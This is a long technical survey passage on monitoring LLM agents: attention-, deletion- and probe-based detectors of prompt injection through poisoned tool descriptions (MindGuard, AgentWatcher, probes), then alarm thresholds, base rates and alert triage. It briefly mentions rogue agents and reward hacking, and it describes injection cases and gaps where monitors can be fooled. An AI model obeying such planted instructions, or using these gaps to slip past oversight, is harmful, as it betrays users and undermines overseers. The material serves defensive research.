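Squaring the weights keeps a long description from looking influential just because it is long. A hundred weights of 0.01 and two weights of 0.5 both add up to 1, but their squares add up to 0.01 and 0.5 respectively.

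The tool's name and its arguments need separate targets because models often copy arguments word for word, which produces strong, concentrated attention. Choosing a tool produces a weaker, more scattered pattern, which the copying would hide if they shared a target.

MindGuard then computes an anomaly score for every tool that the agent did not call:

score(s, t) = w(s, t) / (w(request, t) + w(called tool, t))

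The idea is that a call should depend on what the user asked for and on the description of the tool being called, and hardly at all on the descriptions of other tools. For the name "ReadFile" in the example, the normalised weights might be as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Source | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | 0.15 | |
| Description of ReadFile | 0.25 | |
| Poisoned description | 0.50 | 1.25 |
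| Description of CreateDirectory | 0.10 | 0.25 |

With a threshold of 0.9, MindGuard blocks the call and identifies the poisoned tool as the source. A high score on the arguments would instead indicate an attack that changes the data but not the choice of tool, for example by replacing the recipient of an email.

The rule would also flag a legitimate tool description that tells the model to call a login tool first. The graph includes the results of earlier calls, but the score covers only tool descriptions, so it doesn't account for instructions planted in a web page or an email.

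### What MindGuard detected

Wang and colleagues tested MindGuard with five open models on MCPTox, a benchmark of poisoned descriptions based on real MCP servers. They compared successful attacks with two kinds of harmless call: those made with no poisoned description in the context, and those where the model ignored a poisoned description and did what the user wanted.

The paper's headline result, an average precision of 94 to 99%, comes from the first comparison. In the second, average precision ranged from 82 to 98%. The second comparison is more informative because every case contains planted text and only some of the agents obeyed it. In Sinha's terms, all of these agents were exposed but only some were committed, and attention separated the committed agents from the rest fairly well.

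MindGuard also beat a text monitor, but the comparison favored MindGuard. The text monitor received the request and the tool descriptions and had to decide whether they contained an injection. It did not receive the tool call, so it could not tell whether the agent had followed the injection.

The results for Qwen3-8B without written reasoning show how much depends on the threshold:

| Threshold | Poisoned calls caught | Harmless calls flagged, poisoned text present | Harmless calls flagged, no poisoned text |
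|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100% | 38.9% | 7.5% |
| 0.5 | 97.1% | 13.1% | 1.5% |
| 0.7 | 94.1% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.9 | 91.2% | 0.9% | 0.0% |

The first column is based on only 68 attacks, so each one shifts the figures by 1.5 percentage points. The strictest threshold can miss subtler instructions, which weakens the case for choosing it. Wang and colleagues give two examples of descriptions with such instructions, which they tried on the same model with written reasoning. One instruction was to delete an email permanently before marking it as read, and the resulting call scored 0.51. The other was to add 25 to the longitude of a destination, and that call scored 0.38. A threshold of 0.9 would have missed both calls, and although 0.3 would have caught them, in that setup it flagged 8.2% of harmless calls even when no poisoned text was present. Wang and colleagues found that such instructions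 rarely succeed, which limits the damage.

MindGuard identified the right tool in 95.5 to 100% of the attacks it detected, depending on the model. The analysis took less than a second per call and needed no second model, but it needs attention weights, which fast serving software never stores.

Removing MindGuard's filter for attention sinks cut its average precision on Qwen3-8B by 36%. Raw attention is evidently a poor indicator of what influenced a tool call, and much of MindGuard's success comes from filtering it.

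### Whether attention shows causes

Critics of using attention as evidence argue that an attention weight need not reflect a token's influence on the output. A large weight on an earlier token has almost no effect if the vector that token supplies is close to zero, and later layers can cancel what an earlier one added. Information can also reach the tool call through an intermediate token. For example, the full stop after the planted sentence may collect the sentence's content in an early layer, and the call may then attend to the full stop and barely to the words.

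Recent measurements support the critics. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) gave several models yes-or-no questions about short passages, deleted one sentence at a time, and recorded how far each model's answer shifted. They compared the models using r², the share of the variation in one measurement that another accounts for. Attention to each sentence was strongly correlated between pairs of open models (median r² 0.904), but one model's attention accounted for almost none of the variation in how far another model's answers shifted (median r² 0.005).

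This test is harder on attention than it may appear. It compares one model's attention with a different model's answers, although the close agreement between the models' attention suggests that using a model's own attention weights would not give a much better result. Deleting a sentence can push an answer towards yes or towards no, while an attention weight is never negative, so attention could partly track the size of the effect and still have a low r² with the signed effect. Answering questions about a passage is also a fairly different task from choosing a tool.

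The defenders reply that a detector needs only a measurement that differs between attacks and normal calls, not a full explanation, and MindGuard has such a measurement. Wang and colleagues accept that attention is not strictly causal and that, as earlier work found, someone can manipulate a single attention head without changing the model's output. But they argue that an attacker would have to keep attention low across all heads and layers at once while still getting the model to obey, which should be hard. They offer this as a heuristic and did not test such an attack.

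Both sides can be right, because raising an alarm and explaining it are different uses of attention. The detection results are better evidence than any argument about what attention means if the goal is only to raise an alarm. The objection is stronger when an analyst needs to know which text caused the call. MindGuard's attribution matched the known source in nearly every detected case, but each of those tests had one planted source. In a real investigation nobody knows the source beforehand, so an analyst would still need to check the text that a strong edge points to.

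An edge in a provenance graph, unlike one inferred from attention, records an event that took place. If the kernel logs that process 4127 read the password file, the process did read it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) makes the same distinction for agents. It separates links that the agent's software logs as they happen from links inferred afterwards and links that the agent itself reports. In the example, the software can log that the poisoned description entered the context and that the model then called ReadFile. A claim that the call depended on the description is an inference, whether it comes from attention or from a human reader. If the agent writes that it read the key as a security check, that link is self-reported.

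The logged edge is more reliable, but it marks every text in the context as a possible influence. Attention ranks these influences, but sometimes wrongly.

### Using attention to choose what a monitor reads

If attention is better at finding suspicious text than at judging it, a monitor can use attention to find the text and leave the judgement to something else. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2026) built such a monitor in *AgentWatcher*.

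When an agent proposes an action, AgentWatcher averages the attention from the action's tokens to each token of the outside text, over all heads and layers. It slides a 10-token window along the text to find the place with the highest average. It keeps that window, the 150 tokens before it and the 50 after it, and repeats the search until it has three separate passages. A small language model then reads these roughly 630 tokens together with the user's task, the proposed action and a list of rules. Under one rule, instructions the agent needs for its task do not count as an injection. The small model writes a short justification, gives a verdict, and quotes the planted instruction if it finds one.

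MindGuard and AgentWatcher treat attention sinks in almost opposite ways. MindGuard deletes tokens that attract attention evenly, because they hide the signal. AgentWatcher looks for tokens that attract unusual attention, because models tend to gather the content of a passage in a few tokens, such as full stops. It also keeps the text around those tokens, so the monitor can still read a planted sentence when the attention falls on the punctuation after it.

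The attention weights can come from a different model than the agent's. By default, AgentWatcher runs the agent's text through Llama-3.1-8B, so it also works for closed models. This fits Chlenski and colleagues' finding that attention agrees closely across models, but the weights describe how Llama processes the text, not how the agent reached its decision.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with planted instructions, attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 22% of the time without a defence and at most 1% of the time with AgentWatcher. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell only from 73% to 71%. Using attention to select passages contributed little to this result. When the same monitor read the whole context, it did equally well against attacks, and the agent completed 70% of tasks. Selecting passages helped more on some collections of long documents.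 For example, it cut the success rate of one type of attack from 10% to 3% on a set of programming files, but it made no difference on long government reports.

Each AgentWatcher check took about eight seconds, so Wang, Zou and colleagues suggest running it only before risky actions. AgentWatcher searches the material that the agent retrieves, so an operator would have to add tool descriptions to that material to use it on the directory example.

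### Influence without permission

A more direct way to measure influence is to take a text away and see what changes. *CausalArmor* (2026) uses this method to detect planted instructions. In its simplest form, the influence of a source *s* on a call is

influence(s) = log p(call | everything) − log p(call | everything except s)

If deleting the poisoned description makes the ReadFile call much less likely, the description supported the call. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of methods for interpreting models, describes causal tests of this general kind as the gold standard for finding what matters, but computationally intensive. Testing each source separately in a context with 40 sources takes 40 extra evaluations for each call.

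Even a perfect measure of influence would not show whether the user had authorised an action. Suppose a user asks an agent to send money to Alice without giving her account number. The agent has to look the number up, so the result of the lookup must influence the payment. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) presents 24 cases of this kind, each in two versions. In one version the user supplied the necessary detail, and in the other a legitimate tool did. The user had authorised the same action in both.

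They scored each case with a reconstruction of CausalArmor's measure, which compares how much the user's request supports a call with how much outside text supports it. In all 24 cases, and with both scoring models, the call looked more like an attack when the agent got the detail from a tool. On average, this harmless change moved the score further than replacing Alice with a recipient the user had never approved. The unauthorised payments still looked more suspicious overall, so the measure does respond to attacks, but it also responds strongly to agents' normal work.

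Ahad and colleagues then tested AgentWatcher and found that it reduced successful attacks from 16% to 0%. It also reduced completed tasks from 60% to 28%, a much larger drop than in its developers' own tests. AgentWatcher distinguished authorised from unauthorised actions when the outside text agreed with the user's request, but it flagged both when the text conflicted with the request, even if the agent had ignored the text and done what the user asked.

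MindGuard partly avoids this difficulty by scoring only tool descriptions, since there is seldom a good reason for the description of an unused tool to influence a call. Anyone who extended it to tool results would face the difficulty directly. Attention can help trace where an account number came from, but whether the agent was allowed to use it depends on the user's request and the operator's policy.

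### What activations reveal about planted instructions

A probe on activations can raise an alarm earlier than MindGuard, before the model has written anything. In August 2026, Dong, Liu and colleagues tested this on eight open models, from Qwen3.5-2B to the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 (*Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*).

The experiments ran agents on AgentDojo with 92 workable combinations of four sets of agent instructions, four groups of tasks and six kinds of attack. For most models this meant about 60,000 runs. Before each model response, a linear probe read the activation at the last position. The correct label for that detection point was "exposed" if the most recent tool result contained a planted instruction.

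Dong and colleagues trained the probes on 8 of the combinations. The strictest test used 16 other combinations, in which the agent instructions, tasks and kind of attack were all new. The best probe for each model reached an AUROC between 0.934 and 0.979. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the best layer using the same test data. With Qwen3-8B, a probe also reached 0.965 on two other benchmarks, and 256 training examples were enough to reach 0.909 on the strictest test.

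They also had a language model rewrite the planted instructions until the agent obeyed them. The probes for two models still recognised these turns almost perfectly, scoring 0.999 and 0.992. The rewriting was designed to fool only the agent, so this result gives little evidence of how the probes would perform against an attacker who tries to fool both.

An agent's activations can therefore carry a clear sign of a planted instruction while the agent obeys it. Dong and colleagues used this sign to decide when to warn the model, adding a short warning to the start of its reasoning whenever the probe's score passed 0.5. On difficult tasks with Qwen3-8B, this cut successful attacks from 47.2% to 2.9%, and the agent completed slightly more ordinary tasks than before. Adding the warning on every turn stopped attacks about as well, at 3.6%, but reduced completed tasks from 65.6% to 54.3%. The probe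 therefore helped mainly by leaving out the warning when it wasn't needed. Not every model benefits from the probe. With Gemma-4-31B, a plain warning in the agent's instructions was enough to stop every attack.

The label in this study marks whether the agent has been exposed to an instruction, not whether it has committed to following it. An instruction that the agent read three tool calls earlier no longer counts as exposure, even if the agent is about to act on it. A high score also doesn't identify which sentence is responsible. The probes were trained on instructions in tool results, but in the directory example the instruction is in a tool description from the first turn. A developer would need to test the probe on such cases and perhaps retrain it.

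It is also uncertain what the probes detect. Dong and colleagues asked each model whether it agreed with various statements about its input, and checked which answers correlated with the probe's score. For Qwen3-8B, the strongest correlation was for the statement that a tool's output contained a directive about how to respond. Some harmless tool outputs also contain directives, such as an error message with an instruction to reformat a date.

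### Averaging a probe with a text classifier

Tracing influence is a demanding way to combine evidence. A much simpler one is to let a probe and a text classifier each score the same conversation and take the average. Cunningham and colleagues do this at Anthropic with the two logits:

z = α · z_probe + (1 − α) · z_text

Averaging helps only if the two make different mistakes. In this invented example, a positive logit counts as a flag and α is 0.5:

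| Conversation | Probe | Text classifier | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | +3 | −1 | +1 |
| Harmful | −1 | +2 | +0.5 |
| Harmless | +1 | −3 | −1 |
| Harmless | −3 | +1 | −1 |

Each detector alone misses one harmful conversation and flags one harmless one, but averaging their scores classifies all four conversations correctly. If both detectors had missed the same conversation, the average would have missed it too.

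On the recorded jailbreak attempts, the probe combined with a small text classifier let through far fewer attacks than either alone. Combining two text classifiers took more compute and helped less. Cunningham and colleagues attribute this to the probe and the small text classifier ranking the attempts by suspiciousness less similarly than the two text classifiers did, even though all three were trained on the same kind of data.

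This is good evidence that activations contain information that a text classifier misses, though a lower correlation between rankings doesn't show how many attacks only one of the detectors caught. The size of the gain is less certain, because the researchers tuned α on the test data. But equal weights came close to the best result, so tuning probably didn't matter much. The data were conversations about chemical, biological and similar weapons, not agent sessions, so it is an open question whether the two detectors would complement each other as well on tool calls.

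An average also shares a weakness with joint scores on hosts. It can mark the session in the directory example as suspicious, but an analyst can't use it to trace the ReadFile call back to the poisoned description.

### Detection from tool calls alone

Most organisations that run agents on rented models have no access to activations or attention, so it matters how far they can get with the log. She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, built ProvenanceGuard, which checks each proposed call against the user's request, the tools' documentation and the earlier calls. A language model answers three questions in turn:

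- Does the chosen tool contribute to some part of the task?
- Can every argument be traced to something in the context, and does the call as a whole suit the request?
- Is there another reasonable reading of the request that would lead to a different call?

ProvenanceGuard missed fewer of the runs in which the agent departed from the user's intent than a language model that simply judged each call, because it used more precise questions about the same text. It missed 1.8% of these runs on one benchmark, compared with 42.9% for the language model, and 17.3% on a second, compared with 32.1%.

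She and colleagues designed the system for honest mistakes, such as sending money when the user wanted to request it. It accepts tool documentation as evidence, which an attacker could exploit. Reading a private key contributes nothing to creating a directory, so the first question might stop the call. But the poisoned description presents reading the key as a required step, and a checker that relies on descriptions might accept it. A forged email recipient would be even harder to catch, because the address appears in the documentation.

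Brömme's proposal starts from rules that the operator sets in advance, for example that the user must approve any access to login keys. Its most useful feature for the directory example is that it distinguishes two kinds of missing evidence. If the agent reads the key and the log contains no approval, the system checks whether the approval log was working. It marks the approval as "unobserved" if the log was working and "unknown" if it wasn't. Host detectors that treat a gap in the record as proof that nothing happened could use the same distinction. Brömme also points to related systems, including SentinelAgent, which looks for anomalies in a graph of interactions between agents, and NeuroTaint, which reconstructs afterwards how untrusted material reached a sensitive action.

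A rule about login keys would stop the attack without access to the model's internals, if somebody had thought to write it. Internals would add most when a rule depends on where data came from. MindGuard illustrates this with CaMeL, a system that tracks the source of data and can require that an email's recipient come from the user. CaMeL treats the planning model as trusted, so it labels any address in the plan as the user's. If a poisoned description slips the attacker's address into the plan, the label is wrong and the email goes out. Attention from the address back to the description would reveal the mismatch. This is one worked example, not a measured rate, but it shows a way to combine logs, policies and internals that fits the rest of the evidence. The log shows what the agent did, the policy defines what it was allowed to do, and attention or deletion tests suggest where the data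 came from when the log cannot.

Unlike the log, a probe would add a warning before the call. None of these studies combined activations, attention and the tool log on the same attacks, so nobody knows how much the three together would improve on a good text monitor with access to the request, the descriptions and the call.

Host intrusion detection joins records from different sources, and the same method works for the agent events that the surrounding software logs. It works only partly inside the model, where the links are estimates of influence. These estimates can lead an analyst to a planted instruction, but they cannot establish that the instruction caused the tool call or that the user had not permitted the call.

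## Setting alarm thresholds when attacks are rare

Every detector needs a threshold, the score at which it raises an alarm. Choosing this threshold is hardest when attacks are rare, because false alarms from even a tiny share of the many harmless events can far outnumber the real attacks.

### The base-rate argument

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, used a hypothetical site to explain the problem. The site has a few dozen workstations and one security officer, and it logs a million audit records a day. Attackers break in twice a day and leave traces in about ten records each time, so the base rate of malicious records is about 20 in a million.

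The officer wants to know how likely it is that an alarm is real, which is the detector's precision. If I stands for a malicious event and A for an alarm, then

Pr(I | A) = Pr(I and A) / Pr(A)

The top of the fraction equals Pr(I) · Pr(A | I), the base rate times the recall. The bottom has to cover both sources of alarms, malicious events and harmless ones. With π for the base rate, *r* for the recall and *f* for the false-positive rate, this gives Bayes' rule in the form

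precision = π·r / (π·r + (1 − π)·f)

Suppose the detector catches 90% of malicious events and flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Each day it raises 18 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so its precision is 18/1,018, or just under 2%. The table compares possible improvements.

| Detector | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 18 | 1,000 | 1.8% |
| Catches every malicious event | 20 | 1,000 | 2.0% |
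| Flags 1 in 10,000 harmless events | 18 | 100 | 15% |
| Flags 1 in 100,000 harmless events | 18 | 10 | 64% |

When attacks are rare, lowering the false-positive rate helps far more than achieving perfect recall. Axelsson concluded that the limiting factor for an intrusion detector is its ability to suppress false alarms, and that his site needed a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000. Most anomaly detectors with published results had false-positive rates at least ten times higher.

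He wanted at least half of all alarms to be real, and suspected that even this was too lenient. Nobody had tested how many false alarms security staff would tolerate, so he relied on studies of operators in places like power stations and paper mills. He expected staff to learn to ignore alarms if too large a share were false, even if there were few enough to check them all.

Axelsson called his probabilities subjective, and base rates will differ at other sites, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact rate. With ten times as many malicious events, about 85% of the first detector's alarms would still be false.

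### Base rates for agents

The formula also applies to agents, given a base rate. In *StepShield* (2026), a test of monitors for agents that go rogue, the best monitor was a language model acting as a judge. It caught 95.4% of rogue runs and flagged 5.6% of the others. In the test set, 8.1% of runs were rogue, so about 60% of the judge's alerts were real. If only one run in 1,000 were rogue, 1.7% of its alerts would be real.

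*PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can predict unethical actions before a model carries them out, assumes a similar base rate of 8%. This is the share of malicious queries among users, the closest available substitute for how often models misbehave. Even at 8%, no model reached 70% precision while catching at least three quarters of the unethical cases.

When attacks are rare, even a good detector can raise mostly false alerts. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with a respectable AUROC of 0.879. If 2% of runs were hijacked and the threshold were set to catch 80% of attacks, the detector would raise 12 false alerts for every true one, a precision of 7.6%. If only 0.1% of runs were hijacked, its precision would be 0.4%.

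Precision also depends on the kind of harmless run. At the 2% base rate, the same detector's precision was 11.7% when all the harmless runs were ordinary ones, and 3.9% when all of them were hard to tell from attacks. A precision figure therefore means little without a description of both the base rate and the harmless runs.

Some kinds of misbehaviour have a high base rate, as Goodfire found for reward hacking. If half of all runs involve cheating, a probe with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate has a precision of about 95%. Missed cases then become the main concern instead of false alarms, because nearly one in ten unflagged runs would involve cheating. In Axelsson's example, about two in a million unflagged events are malicious. An operator needs to estimate the base rate separately for each kind of harm before choosing a threshold.

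### Alarming above the highest harmless score

Many developers of host detectors have no recorded attacks to help them choose a threshold, so they set it at the highest score in a separate period of harmless activity, the validation data. Orthrus and Velox both use this rule, and Guerra and colleagues adopted it for their comparison. It replaces the fixed thresholds that developers pick by hand, which Bilot and Pasquier criticise as arbitrary.

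The rule looks very strict, because it would have raised no alarms at all on the validation data. In use, however, the false-positive rate depends on how much validation data the developer had. Moon and colleagues explain why. Take *N*_val validation scores and one new harmless score, all from the same distribution and with no ties. Nothing distinguishes the new score from the rest, so each of the *N*_val + 1 scores is equally likely to be the highest. The new score therefore raises a false alarm with probability

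1 / (N_val + 1)

and among *N*_test new harmless scores,

expected false alarms = N_test / (N_val + 1)

The new scores don't have to be independent of each other, since expected values add up either way. They do have to come from the same distribution as the validation scores. (The exact condition is exchangeability: shuffling all the scores would not change their joint probability.)

The CADETS recording has 111,331 validation nodes and 281,517 harmless nodes in the test period, so the formula predicts 281,517/111,332, or about 2.5 false alarms. The detector that Moon and colleagues examined raised 2.

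They then kept the same trained detector and test scores, but set the threshold from only 500 randomly drawn validation nodes. This change alone made a detector that had raised almost no alarms unusable. Over 100 such draws, the median number of false alarms was 464, and the middle half of the draws ranged from 203 to 869. The formula predicts an average of 562. An average above the median is expected, because a draw that happens to contain no high scores sets a very low threshold and causes many false alarms.

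Developers can choose the false-positive rate by setting the threshold at the *k*-th highest validation score instead of the highest. By the same reasoning, a new harmless score exceeds this threshold with probability *k*/(*N*_val + 1), so the tenth highest of 9,999 validation scores gives a rate of 0.1%. A larger *k* also makes the actual rate more predictable. For independent scores, the actual rate typically differs from the expected rate by a fraction of about 1/√*k*, which is 100% for the highest score and 10% for the hundredth highest.

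None of this helps if the new scores come from a different distribution. The validation data from another recording, CLEARSCOPE, contained only 70 network connections. The detector then raised 10,340 false alarms in the test period, 8,496 of them for connections that had not occurred in training. The length of the period also matters, because a node has more chances to score high in a week than in a day. Thresholds can also fail later, when normal behaviour changes.

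Setting the threshold at the highest validation score can also make it lower than necessary. In one test of Kairos, that score was about 5, and the detector flagged all four attack windows and 38 harmless ones. A fixed cutoff of 100 caught the same four attack windows with one false alarm. But an operator with only harmless data could not have known that the higher cutoff would still catch the attacks.

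### From single chunks to whole sessions

A long agent session gives a monitor many chances to be wrong. If it flags each harmless chunk with probability *f*, and its errors are independent, the probability that it flags at least one of *n* chunks is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

At a false-positive rate of 0.1% per chunk, this gives:

| Harmless chunks in the session | Probability of at least one false alarm |
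|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 500 | 39% |
| 2,000 | 86% |

A monitor that raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless chunks would interrupt about two in five harmless sessions of 500 chunks. To interrupt only 5% of them, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.01% per chunk. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) therefore defines false-alarm risk for a whole sequence, as the probability of an alarm at any step when the sequence is safe.

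The same calculation applies to whole machines. If Axelsson's million records come from 50 machines, each machine produces 20,000 a day. A detector with independent errors and a false alarm rate of 0.1% per record would then falsely flag practically every machine every day. Grouping alarms by machine gives an analyst fewer items to check, but does not by itself make the detector more useful.

Real errors are not independent, because neighbouring chunks share a topic and vocabulary, and a recurrent probe carries state from one chunk to the next. If a penetration tester's session looks suspicious at one point, it probably looks suspicious at several others, so false alarms cluster in fewer sessions than the formula predicts. If every chunk in a session gets the same verdict, a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per chunk flags only 0.1% of sessions. At the opposite extreme, where no session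 has more than one false alarm, the same monitor flags 50% of sessions with 500 chunks.

The same rate per chunk can therefore lead to almost any outcome for users, so developers have to measure whole sessions. For example, the Iris probe flagged 0.8% of chunks in harmless sessions, and the published counts imply about 13 scored chunks per session. If errors were independent and all sessions were equally long, the probe would have flagged about 10% of sessions, but it flagged only 5.44%. Differences in session length may account for part of this gap.

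### How the Iris probe was calibrated

Reflection AI set the probe's thresholds by session because a single false flag can interrupt an otherwise harmless one. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* describes the procedure:

1. Score each chunk by its highest token logit.
2. Find one provisional threshold for users' requests and another for the model's assistance, so that each flags the same share of harmless chunks. A shared threshold would treat the two unequally, because their harmless scores are distributed differently.
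3. Subtract the matching threshold from each chunk's score, and take the largest difference as the score of the session.
4. Move both thresholds by the same amount until the probe flags at most 5% of harmless validation sessions.

In symbols, the session score is

m = max over all chunks c of (s_c − b_role(c))

where *s_c* is the chunk's score and *b* is the provisional threshold for its role. Suppose the thresholds are 2 for requests and 3 for assistance. A session with a request that scores 2.4 and a reply that scores 4.1 has differences of 0.4 and 1.1, so its session score is 1.1. If step 4 raises both thresholds by 1.5, the probe leaves this session alone.

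With 3,846 harmless validation sessions, a 5% target lets the probe flag up to 192 of them. This applies the *k*-th highest rule to sessions with *k* near 192, which should make the threshold far more stable than one that depends on a single extreme score. On the test set, which came from the same sources, the probe flagged 5.44% of harmless sessions (standard error 0.52 percentage points), which is consistent with the target.

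A stricter target for false positives makes the probe miss more harmful activity. When Reflection AI aimed for a 1% false-positive rate, the probe flagged 0.98% of harmless test sessions, but the share of harmful sessions it caught fell from 94.1% to 80.2%. For harmful chunks, the share fell further, from 93.1% to 65.0%.

### Why a 5% target led to 0.56% on coding sessions

Reflection AI then ran the probe, with its thresholds unchanged, on 3,217 harmless sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real users' work with coding agents. It flagged 18 sessions (0.56%) at the 5% setting and three (0.09%) at the 1% setting.

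Length can't explain the low rate, since some of these sessions ran to a million tokens and gave the probe a great many chances to be wrong. The likely explanation is their content. The validation sessions were deliberately difficult, with harmless work that often resembles an attack, while most ordinary programming is nowhere near the boundary of a policy on cyber misuse. The rate also varied widely within the test set:

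| Source of harmless sessions | Flagged at the 5% setting |
|---|---|
| Synthetic campaign | 2.5% |
| Deployment data | 6.9% |
| Handshake, an outside vendor | 9.6% |
| Gray Swan, an outside vendor | 19.3% |
| SWE-chat coding sessions | 0.56% |

The Gray Swan figure is rough, with a standard error of almost nine percentage points. Still, the 5% target applies to the average over one particular mixture of sessions, and individual sources need not match it.

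Detectors set to the same target false-alarm rate can also have different rates on new data. Kimi K3, the text monitor from the earlier comparison, flagged slightly more harmless test sessions than the probe did, but only one of the 3,217 coding sessions. This comparison isn't entirely fair, because Kimi K3 judged whole coding sessions with a separately calibrated threshold, while the probe monitored every token. Another text monitor flagged none of the coding sessions, which is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.12%, or 120 in 100,000 sessions.

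### What an operator can do with these figures

Whether the alarms are worth reading depends largely on the false-positive rate among an operator's own users. Suppose a service handles 100,000 sessions, of which 100 are harmful. The table uses the share of harmful sessions that the probe caught on the test set, which might not hold for attacks hidden in ordinary coding work.

| Setting and kind of harmless session | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
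|---|---|---|---|
| 5% target, difficult sessions | 94 | 5,435 | 1.7% |
| 1% target, difficult sessions | 80 | 979 | 7.6% |
| 5% target, coding sessions | 94 | 559 | 14% |
| 1% target, coding sessions | 80 | 90 | 47% |

On Reflection AI's test set, where 45% of the sessions were harmful, precision at the 5% setting was 93%. The first row uses the same probe and thresholds, and nearly all of the difference in precision comes from the base rate.

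An operator should treat a published false-positive rate as a starting point and measure the rate again on sessions from their own service. A low target rate requires a lot of data. For a target of 0.1%, an operator who sets the threshold at the tenth-highest score needs about 10,000 harmless sessions. Someone also has to read the highest-scoring sessions before counting them as harmless, because even a few real attacks among them would make the threshold too high.

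A low average false alarm rate can hide a much higher rate for one group of users. If 95% of a service's harmless sessions were ordinary coding and 5% were security work as difficult as Reflection AI's test set, the probe would flag about 0.8% of harmless sessions overall, but a third of those false alarms would fall on the security workers. The operator could report the false alarm rate for security work separately, or give verified security teams a different threshold.

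The right threshold also depends on what the alarm triggers. An alarm that stops a session must be right more often than one that triggers a second check, as in a cascade.

New data can also push the rate up. In one of their host experiments, Moon and colleagues set thresholds on validation data to produce at most ten alerts per machine per day. In the test period, which lasted less than two days, the detectors produced 43 a day before any cap on alerts. An operator who had staffed for the target would have had about four times the planned work.

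Axelsson's arithmetic applies fully to model monitors because it depends only on the base rate and the two error rates. As in intrusion detection, developers can also set a threshold from harmless validation data, provided they calibrate on whole sessions and operators check the result on their own traffic.

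## From alerts to investigations

The work of handling alerts depends on how many arrive each day, which the threshold largely determines, and on how long someone needs to find the cause of each one.

### An analyst's work on one alert

Many companies send their alerts to a security operations centre, a team that watches for attacks. Suppose the team receives an alert that process 4127 sent data to an outside address. The analyst on duty has to answer several questions:

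1. Which machine and which employee does the alert concern?
2. What is process 4127, and what started it?
3. Has anyone in the company contacted this address before?
4. What did the process read before it sent the data?
5. Is there an innocent explanation, such as new software or a planned test?
6. If not, what else did the attacker reach, and which machines should the team disconnect?

When an alert turns out to be false, the analyst can skip only the last question of the investigation. To dismiss the alert safely, the analyst has to find its harmless cause, which can take as long as finding a harmful one.

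Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 people who work in security operations centres and then interviewed 21. They confirmed that their tools raise very many false alarms, which people have to check by hand. They attributed most of these to "benign triggers", where the tool correctly detects what it was built to detect but the activity is legitimate in that company, for example an administrator scanning the network. The samples were small, and the study recorded what practitioners believe about their alarms rather than measuring the alarms themselves. Still, it suggests that a more accurate sensor would not remove most false alarms, because the analyst is missing context that the sensor doesn't record.

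For *A Human Capital Model for Mitigating Security Analyst Burnout* (2015), Sundaramurthy and colleagues spent six months studying a company's security operations centre from the inside. They analysed their field notes for recurring causes of burnout and checked the result against notes from a university's centre. They found vicious circles. For example, managers give little authority to analysts with few skills, so these analysts repeat routine work, learn little from it and stay unskilled. Burnt-out analysts judge events poorly and often leave. If they are right, reducing false alarms would help but would not end burnout by itself.

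InfoQ's *Multi-Agent AI for Production Security Operations*, a practitioner's account from a large telecoms company, puts the bottleneck of a mature security operations centre in updating detection rules as attackers change their methods, rather than in triage, the first sorting of alerts. That may well be true for a company with good rules and enough staff, but it is unlikely to be true for a team running a new detector with untested thresholds.

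People who supervise AI agents are also interrupted often. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by default asks its user before it runs a command or changes a file, and users approve 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes the resulting approval fatigue, in which people over time stop paying close attention to what they approve. A person who approves almost every request gets little practice at noticing a harmful one, though the percentage alone does not prove carelessness, since most of the requests were probably harmless.

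### Ranking alerts by their causal history

Analysts who can't read every alert should start with the most suspicious ones. Hassan, Guo and colleagues (2019) built *NoDoze* to rank alerts from existing detectors by how unusual the events behind them are.

1. For each alert, NoDoze builds a graph of the events that led to it and followed from it.
2. It looks up how often each of these events has happened before in the company, compared with other things that the same program does.
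3. It combines the frequencies along each path through the graph, so that a chain of rare events scores higher than one rare event among common ones.
4. It ranks the alerts by the resulting scores and shows the analyst the unusual paths.

In simplified form, the score of a path is

anomaly = 1 − (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)

where each *p* is the relative frequency of one event. Suppose two alerts report the same thing, a program that sent data outside the company. One program is an updater that the system's scheduler starts every night, and the events on its path have frequencies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. Its score is 0.64. The other is process 4127. Browsers sometimes save invoices (0.2), but the desktop almost never runs one as a program (0.01), and such a program seldom contacts outside addresses (0.1). Its score is 0.9998. (The numbers are invented.) A long path multiplies more fractions and so scores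 high even if every step is ordinary, which is why NoDoze also corrects for length.

Hassan and colleagues tested NoDoze on 364 alerts at NEC Labs America, a corporate research laboratory. It consistently ranked the real attacks above the false alarms. They estimated that using a cutoff on the score would remove 84% of false alarms and save analysts more than 90 hours a week, though nobody timed analysts with and without the system. NoDoze's graphs were about a hundred times smaller than those of conventional tracing tools.

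This method can supply some of the context that Alahmadi and colleagues found missing. If an administrator scans the network every Friday, the scan has a common history and moves down the list. An attacker's activity would also move down the list if it relied on programs and routines that are common in the company.

### Grouping alerts into stages of an attack

Even after ranking, each suspicious event has its own alert, so a long attack produces many alerts. *HOLMES* (Milajerdi, Gjomemo and colleagues, 2019) joins these alerts into a single case based on the sequence attackers tend to follow: they get in, gain a foothold, acquire more rights, look around, move to other machines, steal or destroy something, and cover their tracks.

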